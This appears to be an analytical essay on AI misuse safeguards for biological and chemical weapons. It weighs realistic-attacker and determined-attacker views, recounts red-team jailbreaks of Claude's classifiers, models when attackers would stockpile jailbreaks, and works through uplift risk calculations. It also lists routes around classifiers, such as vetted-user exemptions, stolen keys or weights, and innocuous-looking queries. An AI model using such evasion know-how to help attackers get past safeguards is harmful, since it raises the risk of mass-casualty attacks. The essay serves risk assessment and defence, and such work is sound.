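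A more basic failure came to light in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that vetted them couldn't reliably screen out even low-level attackers. The February report, published during that period, described exemptions for one life-sciences company, government users with security clearance and a few hundred other people.

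None of those contractors needed a jailbreak. As with the knocked-over stop sign, a realistic attacker might have found it easier to take contract work than to spend 50 hours trying to beat the classifiers. A developer that adopts the realistic-attacker view therefore has to look for easy ways to avoid its safeguards as well as easy ways to defeat them.

### Who benefits from this view

Developers have a commercial interest in the realistic-attacker view because it lets them release a model they know someone can jailbreak. It also lets them focus safeguards on a few kinds of conversation, which interferes with fewer paying customers than trying to stop all misuse.

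The standard can be so vague that it is hard to show a company has failed to meet it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general direction of OpenAI's misuse safeguards but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. AI News pointed out a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The provision follows from counting only marginal uplift, because a safeguard prevents less harm when attackers can use an unprotected rival. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release could weaken protections across the industry.

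Anthropic's risk reports partly address this by also estimating the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In February, Anthropic rated its contribution to the danger from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and gave the industry-wide case the same rating.

The view also has support from people who don't sell chatbots. Florêncio and Herley made the economic argument more than a decade before developers used it to defend their safeguards. Most of the researchers behind the marginal-risk framework worked at universities or non-profits, but some were at Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. Those companies develop or host open models and benefit if people think the models add little risk.

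This support applies to the general approach and doesn't establish that a weapons project needs months of AI help. Anthropic developed that assumption with specialists from Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and at a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It keeps the details secret to avoid helping attackers, so most outsiders can't check them.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought companies also had an interest in the opposite view, that safety is a property of the model, because a company could then certify a model as safe and know when it was liable for harm. They were more worried about what developers would choose to test. A company that builds the strongest possible hacking system around its own model may discover a danger it can't remove, and would then have to admit that it released the model knowing of the danger. They recommended that outsiders lead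 such tests, but warned that outside groups' funding also needs scrutiny.

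## The view that a few determined attackers carry most of the risk

Likely attackers are mostly unskilled and easily discouraged, and developers have designed their safeguards with them in mind. Those who hold the determined-attacker view think developers should instead worry most about the few who would still be trying after a year, because someone who gives up after an evening would not have started a pandemic anyway.

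### Why one attacker can matter more than thousands

The argument starts from the way harm adds up:

expected harm = sum over all groups of attackers of (number of attackers × marginal uplift × harm if an attack succeeds)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 casual attackers misuse a model, which gives each of them an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person. Together they account for 10 expected deaths. A single determined attacker gets the same extra chance of using a weapon that would kill a million people, and so accounts for 1,000. The developer then adds a filter that stops 9,990 of the casual attackers but not the determined one. The share of attackers who get through falls from 100% to about 0.1%, but expected deaths fall only from 1,010 to just over 1,000.

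How much the worst attacks matter depends on how unequal attacks are. Statisticians often describe very unequal quantities, such as personal wealth, with a power law. Under a power law, the chance that an attack kills more than x people shrinks in proportion to 1/x^α, and a smaller α means more inequality. If α is above 1, the worst fraction f of attacks causes this share of all the harm:

f^(1 − 1/α)

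If harm per attack follows a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the worst 1% of attacks cause about 5% of the harm when α = 3 and 46% when α = 1.2. Nobody can estimate α for AI-assisted attacks, because there have been too few serious attacks of this kind.

A few attackers probably account for most of the risk from biological weapons, since a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker has finished. Anthropic cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19. It prioritizes pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because the expected harm would be substantial even if few people tried to use them. It is less worried about chemical weapons. An attacker would probably need many chemical attacks to do comparable damage, and investigators would have a chance to intervene after the early ones.

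Anthropic therefore accepts that some attackers could do far more harm than others. Its critics doubt that its safeguards would stop the most dangerous ones.

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1% a year, the chance of a decade without one would still be about 90%. A developer who waits for a pattern of failures before responding may get no warning before the first catastrophic attack.

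The same arithmetic can justify almost any restriction if an analyst assumes a large enough harm. It also requires an estimate of uplift for capable attackers, which could be small because someone who already knows how to make a weapon has less to learn from a chatbot.

### What two real attackers had and lacked

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is probably the best-known case of a determined group. By the mid-1990s it had thousands of members, great wealth, its own buildings and several trained scientists. It spent years trying to make biological weapons, including botulinum toxin and anthrax, and released material in and around Tokyo several times. Investigators have linked no deaths to those releases. The anthrax it sprayed from a Tokyo building in 1993 was an animal vaccine strain that is practically harmless to people.

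The sect had more success with chemical weapons. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about 20 people and injured thousands. But its factory never produced the tonnes of sarin the sect had planned, and the sarin its members released on the subway was impure.

Aum had intent, money, premises and time, which are most of the things the realistic-attacker view expects attackers to lack. It seems to have lacked the practical skill to work out why its biological weapons work was failing. A model that could troubleshoot laboratory work might have supplied some of that skill, though nobody can know whether it would have been enough. Having to spend a week on a jailbreak would not have deterred a group that kept going through years of failure.

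The anthrax letters of 2001 are a very different case. That September and October, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for many years at a US Army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him. A panel of the US National Research Council later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

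If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the bacteria, the equipment and the expertise, and a chatbot would have added very little. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, which helped limit the deaths, as did the method of attack. Some of the letters told the reader that they contained anthrax, so the sender may not have been trying to kill as many people as possible.

These cases suggest that marginal uplift may be greatest for people of intermediate skill, who have resources and some training but keep failing at particular steps. They also know enough to spot some of a model's mistakes, so a jailbreak that makes answers worse would hinder them less than it would a novice. Aum shows that such people exist, but two cases are too few to show how common they are.

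### Ten hours or forty

In February 2026, people arguing on the forum LessWrong discussed how much having to jailbreak a model would delay such a group. Anthropic had just issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He counted resistance to jailbreaks for a few especially dangerous uses as a partial success of the old policy, but was unsure whether it had been worth the effort.

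Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He believed that roughly ten hours' work could jailbreak basically any model, a tiny fraction of the time a biological weapon would take. He thought it at least 75% likely that jailbreaking would never be more than a moderate obstacle. He meant jailbreaks for a particular question, and accepted that nobody had published an easy universal one. He added that he had spent only about five hours thinking about the subject and might be wrong.

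Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that Habryka's example concerned a chemical weapon. Anthropic's stronger protections covered only biological weapons when they launched in May 2025. Thomas guessed that similar help with a dangerous pathogen would be much harder to get, especially with the better classifiers of 2026. He asked for evidence that anyone had managed it without enormous effort. Habryka conceded that he might have misread the example.

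The example came from FAR.AI, the non-profit that later ranked models by the cost of jailbreaking them. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, described the test in posts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Claude 4 You* (2025). In six hours, the testers found a simple trick for the opening prompt that got past Claude Opus 4's input filter, which then flagged none of their later questions. When the output filter blocked an answer, they could usually get one by rephrasing the question. Someone from Anthropic pointed out at the time, in a comment on *Claude 4 You*, that the attack was chemical and so outside the strongest protections.

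A member of the team that ran the test confirmed that Thomas was right and apologised for the confusion, explaining that they had missed a footnote in Anthropic's announcement. But the team had later got past the biological filters too, in about 40 person-hours. Anthropic fixed the weakness once the team reported it. The team member did not know how likely it was that other weaknesses remained.

This correction helps Habryka's argument more than it hurts it. Forty hours is four times his estimate, but in that time the team developed a general method that worked in a range of settings. If a weapons project takes one person six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, then 40 hours adds 4%. Ten hours for each question could be a much bigger obstacle, because someone who needed 50 answers and had to start afresh each time would spend 500 hours on jailbreaks.

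Two other commenters raised difficulties that a count of hours leaves out. One noted that an attacker has to send many requests to find a jailbreak, which makes them easier for the developer to catch. The other asked how the attacker would know that an answer was correct, since a jailbroken model might give half a dozen plausible recipes, most of them wrong. A reader of the sarin instructions thought that one of the timings was absurd and that nobody could simply order the necessary chemicals.

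The testers were also experts, and other experts' measurements of how hard models are to jailbreak vary widely. Davies reported that the time his team needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. In FAR.AI's 2026 ranking, about 1,500 combinations of jailbreak techniques produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. A determined attacker can start with whichever capable model is easiest to jailbreak.

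Thomas conceded that focusing on universal jailbreaks is not well justified if attackers can do their own jailbreaking. A group with a skilled jailbreaker, unlike a novice, can build a new jailbreak for each question and teach its other members how. The Cognitive Revolution describes Boko Haram cells training one another to jailbreak models.

Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that Anthropic's protections were meant only to make jailbreaking harder and easier to detect, never to stop a sufficiently determined attacker. If each answer needs its own workaround, each workaround is another chance to fail or be noticed. If, hypothetically, the chance of detection were 5% per answer, an attacker who needed 50 answers would have a 92% chance of being noticed at least once. Detection helps only if the developer acts on it and the attacker can't easily come back under another name.

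### Keeping the best jailbreak for later

Tests of current safeguards might also mislead if the strongest attackers are keeping their methods secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* explains why they might do this. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the developer to discover and fix. An attacker who saves a jailbreak can use it later on a more capable model, if it still works.

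The post turns this into a simple model. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has an even chance of still working. Let t be the number of months in which AI capabilities double, and d the number of months the attacker waits. The chance that the jailbreak still works is 2^(−d/h). A working jailbreak is worth 1 unit today, 2 units after one doubling, 3 after two, and so on, which is 1 + d/t. The expected value of waiting is therefore

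V(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

At any moment, waiting slightly longer raises the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/(t + d) per month and lowers the chance of success at a rate of (ln 2)/h. The best time to act is when these rates are equal:

d = h/ln 2 − t

If this is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. For t, the post suggests 4.3 months, a recent estimate by the evaluation group METR of how quickly the length of task that AI can complete is doubling. The results for four possible half-lives are:

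| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance that it still works | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Almost none | 99% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | Nearly 7 years | 39% | 7.8 times |

The half-life matters a great deal, and nobody has measured it for private jailbreaks. Secret flaws in ordinary software survive for a median of about five years, according to an estimate the post cites. Jailbreaks of hosted models probably don't last as long, because the company hosting the model can see attempts to use them, and Anthropic has changed its classifiers repeatedly. If the half-life is below about three months, there is no reason to wait.

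The result also depends on the payoff growing by the same amount with every doubling. If the payoff doubled each time, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life longer than 4.3 months would do best to wait forever. If the payoff levelled off, the attacker would do best to act sooner. For a biological weapon, the payoff might jump suddenly, because a model could be of little use until it can solve the one problem holding up the project.

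The model also treats the attack as a single event, but a weapons project might need the jailbreak to keep working for another six months. With a 12-month half-life, a jailbreak that works at the start has a 71% chance of lasting that long, and probably less because using it makes discovery more likely. The model leaves out the chance that the attacker is arrested, loses interest or sees a rival use the same method first.

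Waiting by attackers partly helps defenders. In the 12-month case, more than half of the withheld jailbreaks have stopped working by the time their owners want them. But waiting also weakens the evidence, because the attacks developers see would be weaker than those they will eventually face. Skilled hackers who have no interest in today's models may also start making jailbreaks once the models are worth the effort.

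According to the post, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but it gives no example. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz similarly suggested that some groups might be able to steal model weights, the parameters that make up a model, but are saving a method that would work only once. The absence of known attacks is consistent with this suspicion, but equally consistent with no such groups existing.

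If many would-be attackers are waiting for much stronger models, some of them should act when one is released, so such releases offer a partial test. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted up to August, and only one case involved its most capable class of models. This is weak evidence against a large hidden group of waiting attackers, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 only since June and the company can report only the misuse it catches.

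### Other routes to the same help

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered how someone might get sustained help without a published universal jailbreak. It judged every alternative less likely than the use of a published one, but some of its reasons are much stronger than others.

Its best evidence concerns attackers who find their own private jailbreaks. Since May 2025, an average of more than 100 hackers a month had been trying to win its rewards for universal jailbreaks. They and other testers had found only a limited number, and many of these relied on overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one weakness might also block jailbreaks that nobody had reported. But the hackers were working for money on eight set questions, and a group planning mass murder might put in far more effort than the reward would justify.

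Anthropic's assessment of black markets for jailbreaks relies mostly on reasoning about what buyers and sellers would do. The firms it pays to search hidden parts of the internet had found no universal jailbreaks there, but Anthropic admits that they may have failed to get into the places where people trade them. A group that can make its own jailbreaks also doesn't need a market.

An attacker might instead become one of the trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from its classifiers, or steal such a user's access key. A single life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and Anthropic expected to grant more over time. It thought its vetting and its searches for leaked keys made either route unlikely, though not implausible. Anthropic was judging its own procedures, and the unfiltered contractor chats that The Next Web reported in August are evidence against its conclusion.

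Anthropic's answer on stolen weights largely leaves out determined attackers. The company believes theft would be difficult for most people, but it explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. It also thinks a thief probably couldn't make a stolen model widely available without the company finding out, but this offers no protection against a thief who keeps the model for private use.

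Someone might also learn enough by asking questions that look innocent. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it designed its classifiers to limit such tactics, but the report gives no measurement of how well they do so. Anthropic removed another route from the published version for safety reasons, so outsiders can't assess it.

Even if each route is unlikely to work, an attacker who can try several has a better chance of success. If six independent routes each had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be nearly 6%. Anthropic rates the overall danger as very low, but in words rather than numbers, so readers can't see how it combined the routes.

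Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, accepts the company's conclusion that the risk from known biological weapons is low for now. He argues that an attacker has to find a jailbreak and avoid Anthropic's monitoring, and that few people want to cause such harm, most of them unsophisticated. He knew of no attack, or even serious failed attempt, that had used AI help. This is a good argument about the number of attackers, but it depends on capable ones staying rare.

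### Teams with money and experts

Anthropic treats well-resourced teams as a separate danger. It is concerned that a group with expert help could create a new kind of weapon far more destructive than Covid-19. The company thinks this would take several unlikely events in a row: a serious attempt in breach of international agreements, success in making the weapon, and its release. But it also cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist.

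The company recommends that the whole industry adopt a stricter standard for this danger. To protect against novices and small teams, it asks developers to make jailbreaks hard to sustain and to guard against opportunistic theft of weights. For expert-backed teams, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it expects that developers will need to monitor how people use the model and meet the fourth of five security levels defined by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That level should withstand most routine operations by leading state hackers. Mowshowitz doubted that monitoring would be enough, given how easily people can still jailbreak models.

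In February, Anthropic rated the risk from such teams as low, with substantial uncertainty, because it thought Claude Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to help them. In one trial, experts with doctorates wrote plans for reconstructing a difficult virus. The plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 the company required to rule out the danger. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model over two days found that it sped up their reading and produced many ideas, but also invented citations and was poor at telling valuable ideas from implausible ones.

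This is real evidence, but it has little bearing on later models. Anthropic saw a large jump in capability between Opus 4.6 and its successor, Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz's review of the August edition, notes that the company has also narrowed its threshold for this danger, which now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. That threshold fits a group like Aum, which had money but lacked know-how, better than it fits a team of experts whom a model only helps to work faster.

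If a model becomes capable enough, the existing filters may not help much. As of February, Anthropic had not extended them to every way an expert team might use a model, because that could block a lot of valuable medical research. It wasn't sure that any way of making the risk very low would do society more good than harm.

States are harder still to keep out. Karnofsky wrote that once models became capable enough, the old policy seemed to require protecting their weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps resisting those attackers' jailbreaks. Anthropic's leaders thought models could reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development or restricting models to very limited settings, and he opposed doing either while competitors carried on. Habryka replied that he had been telling Anthropic's staff for years that they could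 not protect their models from state hackers.

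## Converting attackers' effort into an estimate of risk

A jailbreak that takes forty hours might put off nearly everyone or nobody, depending on how long attackers are willing to work and what they could do without the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes a calculation that combines these three facts into an estimate of expected harm.

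A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The UK AI Security Institute worked on this one with outside researchers. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that a developer needs a measure of how well safeguards work, and a threshold for that measure, before it can base a release decision on safeguard tests.

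The safety case concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the model adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm, measured, for example, in deaths per year.

### Measuring the effort

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of an attack. A red team then tries to get answers from the protected model, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). The developer records how many requests each tester completes over time. It then combines and extends these records into a curve, E(r), which gives the time an attacker must spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

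The shape of this curve depends on how universal the jailbreaks are. E(r) stops rising once the attacker has found a jailbreak that works on every question, but it rises with every answer if each question needs its own jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues set the conditions of the test to favour the attacker, so that the developer is more likely to overestimate the risk than underestimate it. Testers may start with the easiest requests, retry after seeing their scores, and use any jailbreak they can find or buy online. The developer hires skilled people, pays them for success and doesn't give them shares in the company. The developer also runs a separate test to estimate how much time an attacker would lose to account bans, and adds this to the total.

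A more realistic test would penalise wrong answers heavily, because a novice who follows bad advice loses time. Both versions work properly only if testers don't already know the answers, but people who work on the same questions for months learn them. An even more lenient test avoids this problem by telling testers in advance what information to look for.

### The uplift model

The uplift model needs several other inputs, most of which come from specialists' judgement and tests of the model without safeguards.

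| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year |
| D | Expected damage from each success |
| f(t) | How the time that attackers will spend, t, varies between attempts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t if the developer doesn't release the model |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unsafeguarded model |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with a safeguarded model |
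| Q | Requests an attacker would make per day to an unsafeguarded model |

The risk without the model is

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

and the risk with the safeguarded model is

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integral is an average. It takes the chance of success for each length of attempt and weights it by how common attempts of that length are. The uplift is the difference between the two risks:

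U = R(post) − R(none)

Nobody has to estimate p_post directly, because it follows from the unsafeguarded curve and the evasion cost:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker makes two requests a day, or 60 in 30 days. If evading safeguards for those requests adds 20 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have reached in 30. Safeguards shift the curve of success probability over time to the right, so an attacker who gives up after 40 days is less likely to have succeeded.

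The paper's second equation, for R(none), has a misprint. It uses p_pre, the curve for the unsafeguarded model, but the definitions require p_none. As printed, the equation would compare the safeguarded model with an unsafeguarded one. Since safeguards can only slow attackers down in this risk model, the uplift would never be above zero, and every release would look harmless. The formula for R(none) above corrects this.

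The no-AI curve is easy to neglect in practice too. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize safety evaluations for concentrating on benchmarks, outside annotators and red-teaming, and want researchers to measure marginal uplift instead.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, of which 80 last one month, 18 last six months and 2 last two years. Safeguards delay useful help by three months for every attacker. Someone who tries for six months therefore gets only three months of useful help, and someone who tries for one month gives up before getting any.

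| | One month | Six months | Two years | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 80 | 18 | 2 | |
| Chance of success without AI | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.038 |
| Chance with an unsafeguarded model | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 0.360 |
| Chance with a safeguarded model | 0 | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.164 |

The unsafeguarded model adds 0.360 − 0.038 = 0.322 successes a year. The safeguarded model adds 0.164 − 0.038 = 0.126, which is about 61% less.

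This result favours the realistic-attacker view. The safeguards fail the worst-case standard because anyone willing to spend three months can defeat them, yet they remove more than half of the added risk.

The calculation also partly supports the determined-attacker view. Safeguards remove only a tenth of the two-year attackers' uplift, because three months is a small part of a two-year project. These attackers make up 2% of attempts, but they account for 25% of the uplift without safeguards and 57% with them. If each of their attacks did ten times as much damage as any other, safeguards would reduce the total added harm by only 26%.

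The worst-case view is most accurate if a universal jailbreak becomes public and stays unpatched. Evasion then takes nearly no effort for anyone, and the uplift returns to 0.322. A narrow jailbreak that unlocks one answer would barely change the curve.

A 61% reduction can still leave too much risk. If each successful attack killed 10,000 people, the safeguarded model would add 1,260 expected deaths a year. Two AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, count a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as catastrophic. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident, which a developer also needs.

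Estimates of relative reductions are more robust than estimates of total harm. If the true number of attempts were ten times higher, the expected deaths would be ten times higher too, but the reduction would still be 61%. Changing the damage per success would also leave the reduction the same, if the damage is equal for all attackers. A developer could therefore use the model to compare two sets of safeguards without knowing how many attackers there are, but would still need to know how long their attempts last. If 4 attempts in 100 lasted two years and 16 lasted six months, the reduction would fall to 50%.

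The formula can also go wrong when safeguards are very strong. If evading them took six months, the six-month attackers would spend all their time on jailbreaks and their chance of success would be zero, which is lower than the 0.1% they had without AI. The developer would then get credit for preventing attacks by wasting attackers' time. A sensible attacker would give up on the chatbot and carry on without it, so an analyst should use the higher of the chances with and without AI.

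### A universal jailbreak after release

A developer can't rely on its pre-release measurement of the effort needed to evade its safeguards, because many more people will look for jailbreaks after release. Clymer and colleagues describe a developer that follows three policies. It releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working for as long as the model is available. If it predicts from an evaluation that the risk will exceed the threshold, it improves the safeguards or restricts access within a month.

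The team simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak to check whether a one-month response would be fast enough. The simulation starts attempts at random times and moves each one along the safeguarded curve until the jailbreak appears. It then finds the point on the unsafeguarded curve with the same chance of success and continues the attempt from there. In the example, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a response within one month would be in time.

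The lag arises because attackers still have to do the work. In the invented example above, suppose a jailbreak removes the three months of work needed for evasion when the model is adding 0.126 successes a year. One month later, the one-month attackers who started that day finish with their full 0.1% chance of success, and the rate rises to 0.206. The six-month attackers who finish in the first three months had already done the evasion work, so they gain nothing. Those who finish later do benefit, so the rate reaches 0.314 after six months and 0.322 after two years.

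The developer in this example would have more than three months to respond with a threshold of 0.25, but slightly less than one month with a threshold of 0.2. The safety of a one-month rule therefore depends heavily on how close the risk was to the threshold before the jailbreak and how many attackers have short projects. Clymer and colleagues call their choice of one month arbitrary and note that responding within a month would be too slow if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

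The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts. This seems doubtful, because news of a working jailbreak might encourage people who had not planned to try. More attempts would raise the risk and could shorten the lag.

The published outline of the simulation's code also appears to contain an error. After the jailbreak, it calculates an attacker's total chance of success, then adds the chance from before the jailbreak a second time. An attacker with a 0.4% chance would immediately jump to about 0.8%. This error would exaggerate the risk and make the lag look shorter, so it would not make the one-month rule look safer than it is. The program that produced the results may not contain the same error.

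### What the model assumes

The uplift model relies on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk.

The team defines an attempt as a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks, so the model assumes that nobody succeeds sooner. That assumption may be reasonable for a biological weapon but not for cyberattacks, where OpenAI's Astra built a working exploit within 12 hours.

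Another assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed and the attempts are spread evenly over time. But a capable model might tempt people who would otherwise not have tried. A developer could allow for this by using a high value of *a* when estimating the risk with the model, but it shouldn't use the same high value for the risk without it. That would count some of the new attackers' successes as harm that would have happened anyway.

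The model treats attempts as independent. If successes tend to cluster, perhaps because several people copy the same instructions, the average number of successes per year can stay the same while the worst years become much worse. A government preparing for a disaster would care about those worst years.

Clymer and colleagues assume that AI affects the risk only by changing how likely an attacker is to succeed in a given time. In their estimate, AI doesn't change D, the damage from each success, although a better model might help someone choose a worse weapon. Society can reduce D, for example by preparing better for an attack, even if the chatbot is no harder to jailbreak.

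The formula also assumes that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unsafeguarded model. Real attackers might skip questions that the model refuses and look up the answers elsewhere, which would make the safeguards less effective than the formula estimates. The test allows some flexibility because the red team can choose the order of its requests.

The last assumption is that an attacker makes a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from making more. In the imaginary safety case, experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of the day. Like Anthropic's assumption that attackers need months of access, this assumption fails if one long session is enough.

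The model is also limited to novices, whom the team defines as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Even the two-year attackers in the worked example are novices, so they don't represent a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which had scientists and great wealth. The safety case deals with such groups through a separate claim that the AI can't add much risk except by helping novices. If that claim is wrong, even a perfect estimate of the risk from novices would understate the total risk.

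Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They still think an uncertain model is usually better than none, but warn against being so cautious about every input that the result is a false alarm. They also say their kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work.

The argument can be weaker than any of its parts. It holds only if the requests are representative, the testers try hard, the model behaves normally during tests, and several other claims are true. If there were ten such claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%.

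### From test results to expected deaths

The uplift model takes the number of attackers and their chances of success as given. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, tried to estimate such figures for biological weapons in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). Righetti asked how much more likely an epidemic would become if tests showed that AI could teach people to make viruses.

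The report considers individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. In the main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps them produce an attack plan that a panel of experts would call satisfactory.

Righetti's calculation has six inputs. A is the number of people of a given type, and L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory. O allows for people being caught or stopped. R is the share of capable people who would try in a given year, E is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. This E is not the evasion cost in the uplift model.

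Four of the inputs vary by type of person. Righetti set O at about 67% for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and 33% for everyone else, with or without AI. The table gives the other three, with arrows showing changes from the baseline to the AI scenario.

| | People with doctorates in laboratory biology | People with science or engineering degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
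| Share who could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Capable people who would try each year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti estimated that an attack has about a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, with or without AI, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. Because every input is uncertain, he gave each one a range and ran simulations that drew values from those ranges. With AI, the median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0% a year, and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. In a more dangerous scenario, where AI also helps find viruses that could cause an epidemic, expected deaths reached 50,000 a year.

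Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records then gave their own estimates. Their medians were similar but somewhat lower, with the chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000.

This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the reviewers were commenting on Righetti's report and may have anchored on its numbers. His 90% range for deaths in the main AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, a difference of about 250 times. Readers could reasonably disagree about whether that is a tolerable risk or a national emergency. The ranges also extend much further above the central estimates than below them, which makes the average of the simulations higher than the median.

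In this scenario, multiplying the figures in the table gives about 0.017 attempts a year by capable people without AI and 0.19 with it, before allowing for anyone being stopped. About 95% of the increase comes from people without a biology doctorate. If that is right, safeguards aimed at novices would address most of the added danger from very small groups. But the scenario leaves out large groups and states, and it assumes that AI makes biologists no more likely to attempt an attack.

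Righetti's estimates are for a model without further safeguards, so a developer could in principle use them as the starting point for the uplift model. The two methods are hard to combine, though, because Righetti's attackers may have a doctorate or as much as $1 million, and he estimates their chances by education rather than by how long they spend. A developer would have to estimate how the chance of making a virus grows with each month of effort, and there is little evidence on that.

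### Who has used such models

No developer appears to have published the uplift model with its own numbers filled in. Outside researchers have done more, mostly for cyberattacks.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the organisation SaferAI. An analyst chooses attack scenarios and, for each one, estimates the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of completing each step and the damage they do. The first estimates assume little or no use of AI. Experts then estimate how each number would change if a model reached a certain score on a benchmark, and a simulation combines their answers into a range of possible damage. Because there are few suitable experts, the team also explored using language models to make some of the estimates.

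SaferAI applied the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which contains nine models of cyberattacks. Unlike the uplift model, these allow AI to change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks and the damage from each successful attack. In the results, AI made attacks faster, more effective and wider in reach, though the estimates are very uncertain. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are still better than words like "significantly", because people can check them later. For example, if a model predicts that damages will rise tenfold and they don't, its makers will know that something was wrong.

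Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used a similar calculation to compare companies' rules for dangerous models:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For attacks that need several steps in a row, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier ones worked. Small improvements across the steps therefore compound. An attacker with an 80% chance at each of five steps succeeds 33% of the time, and raising each chance to 90% raises the overall chance to 59%.

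Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm by a number for how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 for access through a public service, lower for access limited to vetted users, and can be higher for an open-weight model, because people can copy it and remove its safeguards. This multiplier replaces the whole evasion test in the uplift model, and the team admits that the evidence for its value is weaker than for anything else in the calculation. Their starting estimate of what cybercrime costs the world each year is also uncertain, at $500 billion with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

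They chose most of their other numbers themselves, as illustrations. For biological weapons, they decided the evidence was too thin to justify any numerical threshold. Righetti had produced an estimate from much the same kind of evidence, but for a different purpose. A very wide range can help people see where they disagree, whereas a regulator's rule needs a number that most people can accept.

Among developers, Anthropic has come closest to using these methods. Its February 2026 report cites Righetti's paper as preliminary evidence that AI could make biological or chemical attacks materially more likely. The company also expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, which is one of the few published figures usable in an uplift model.

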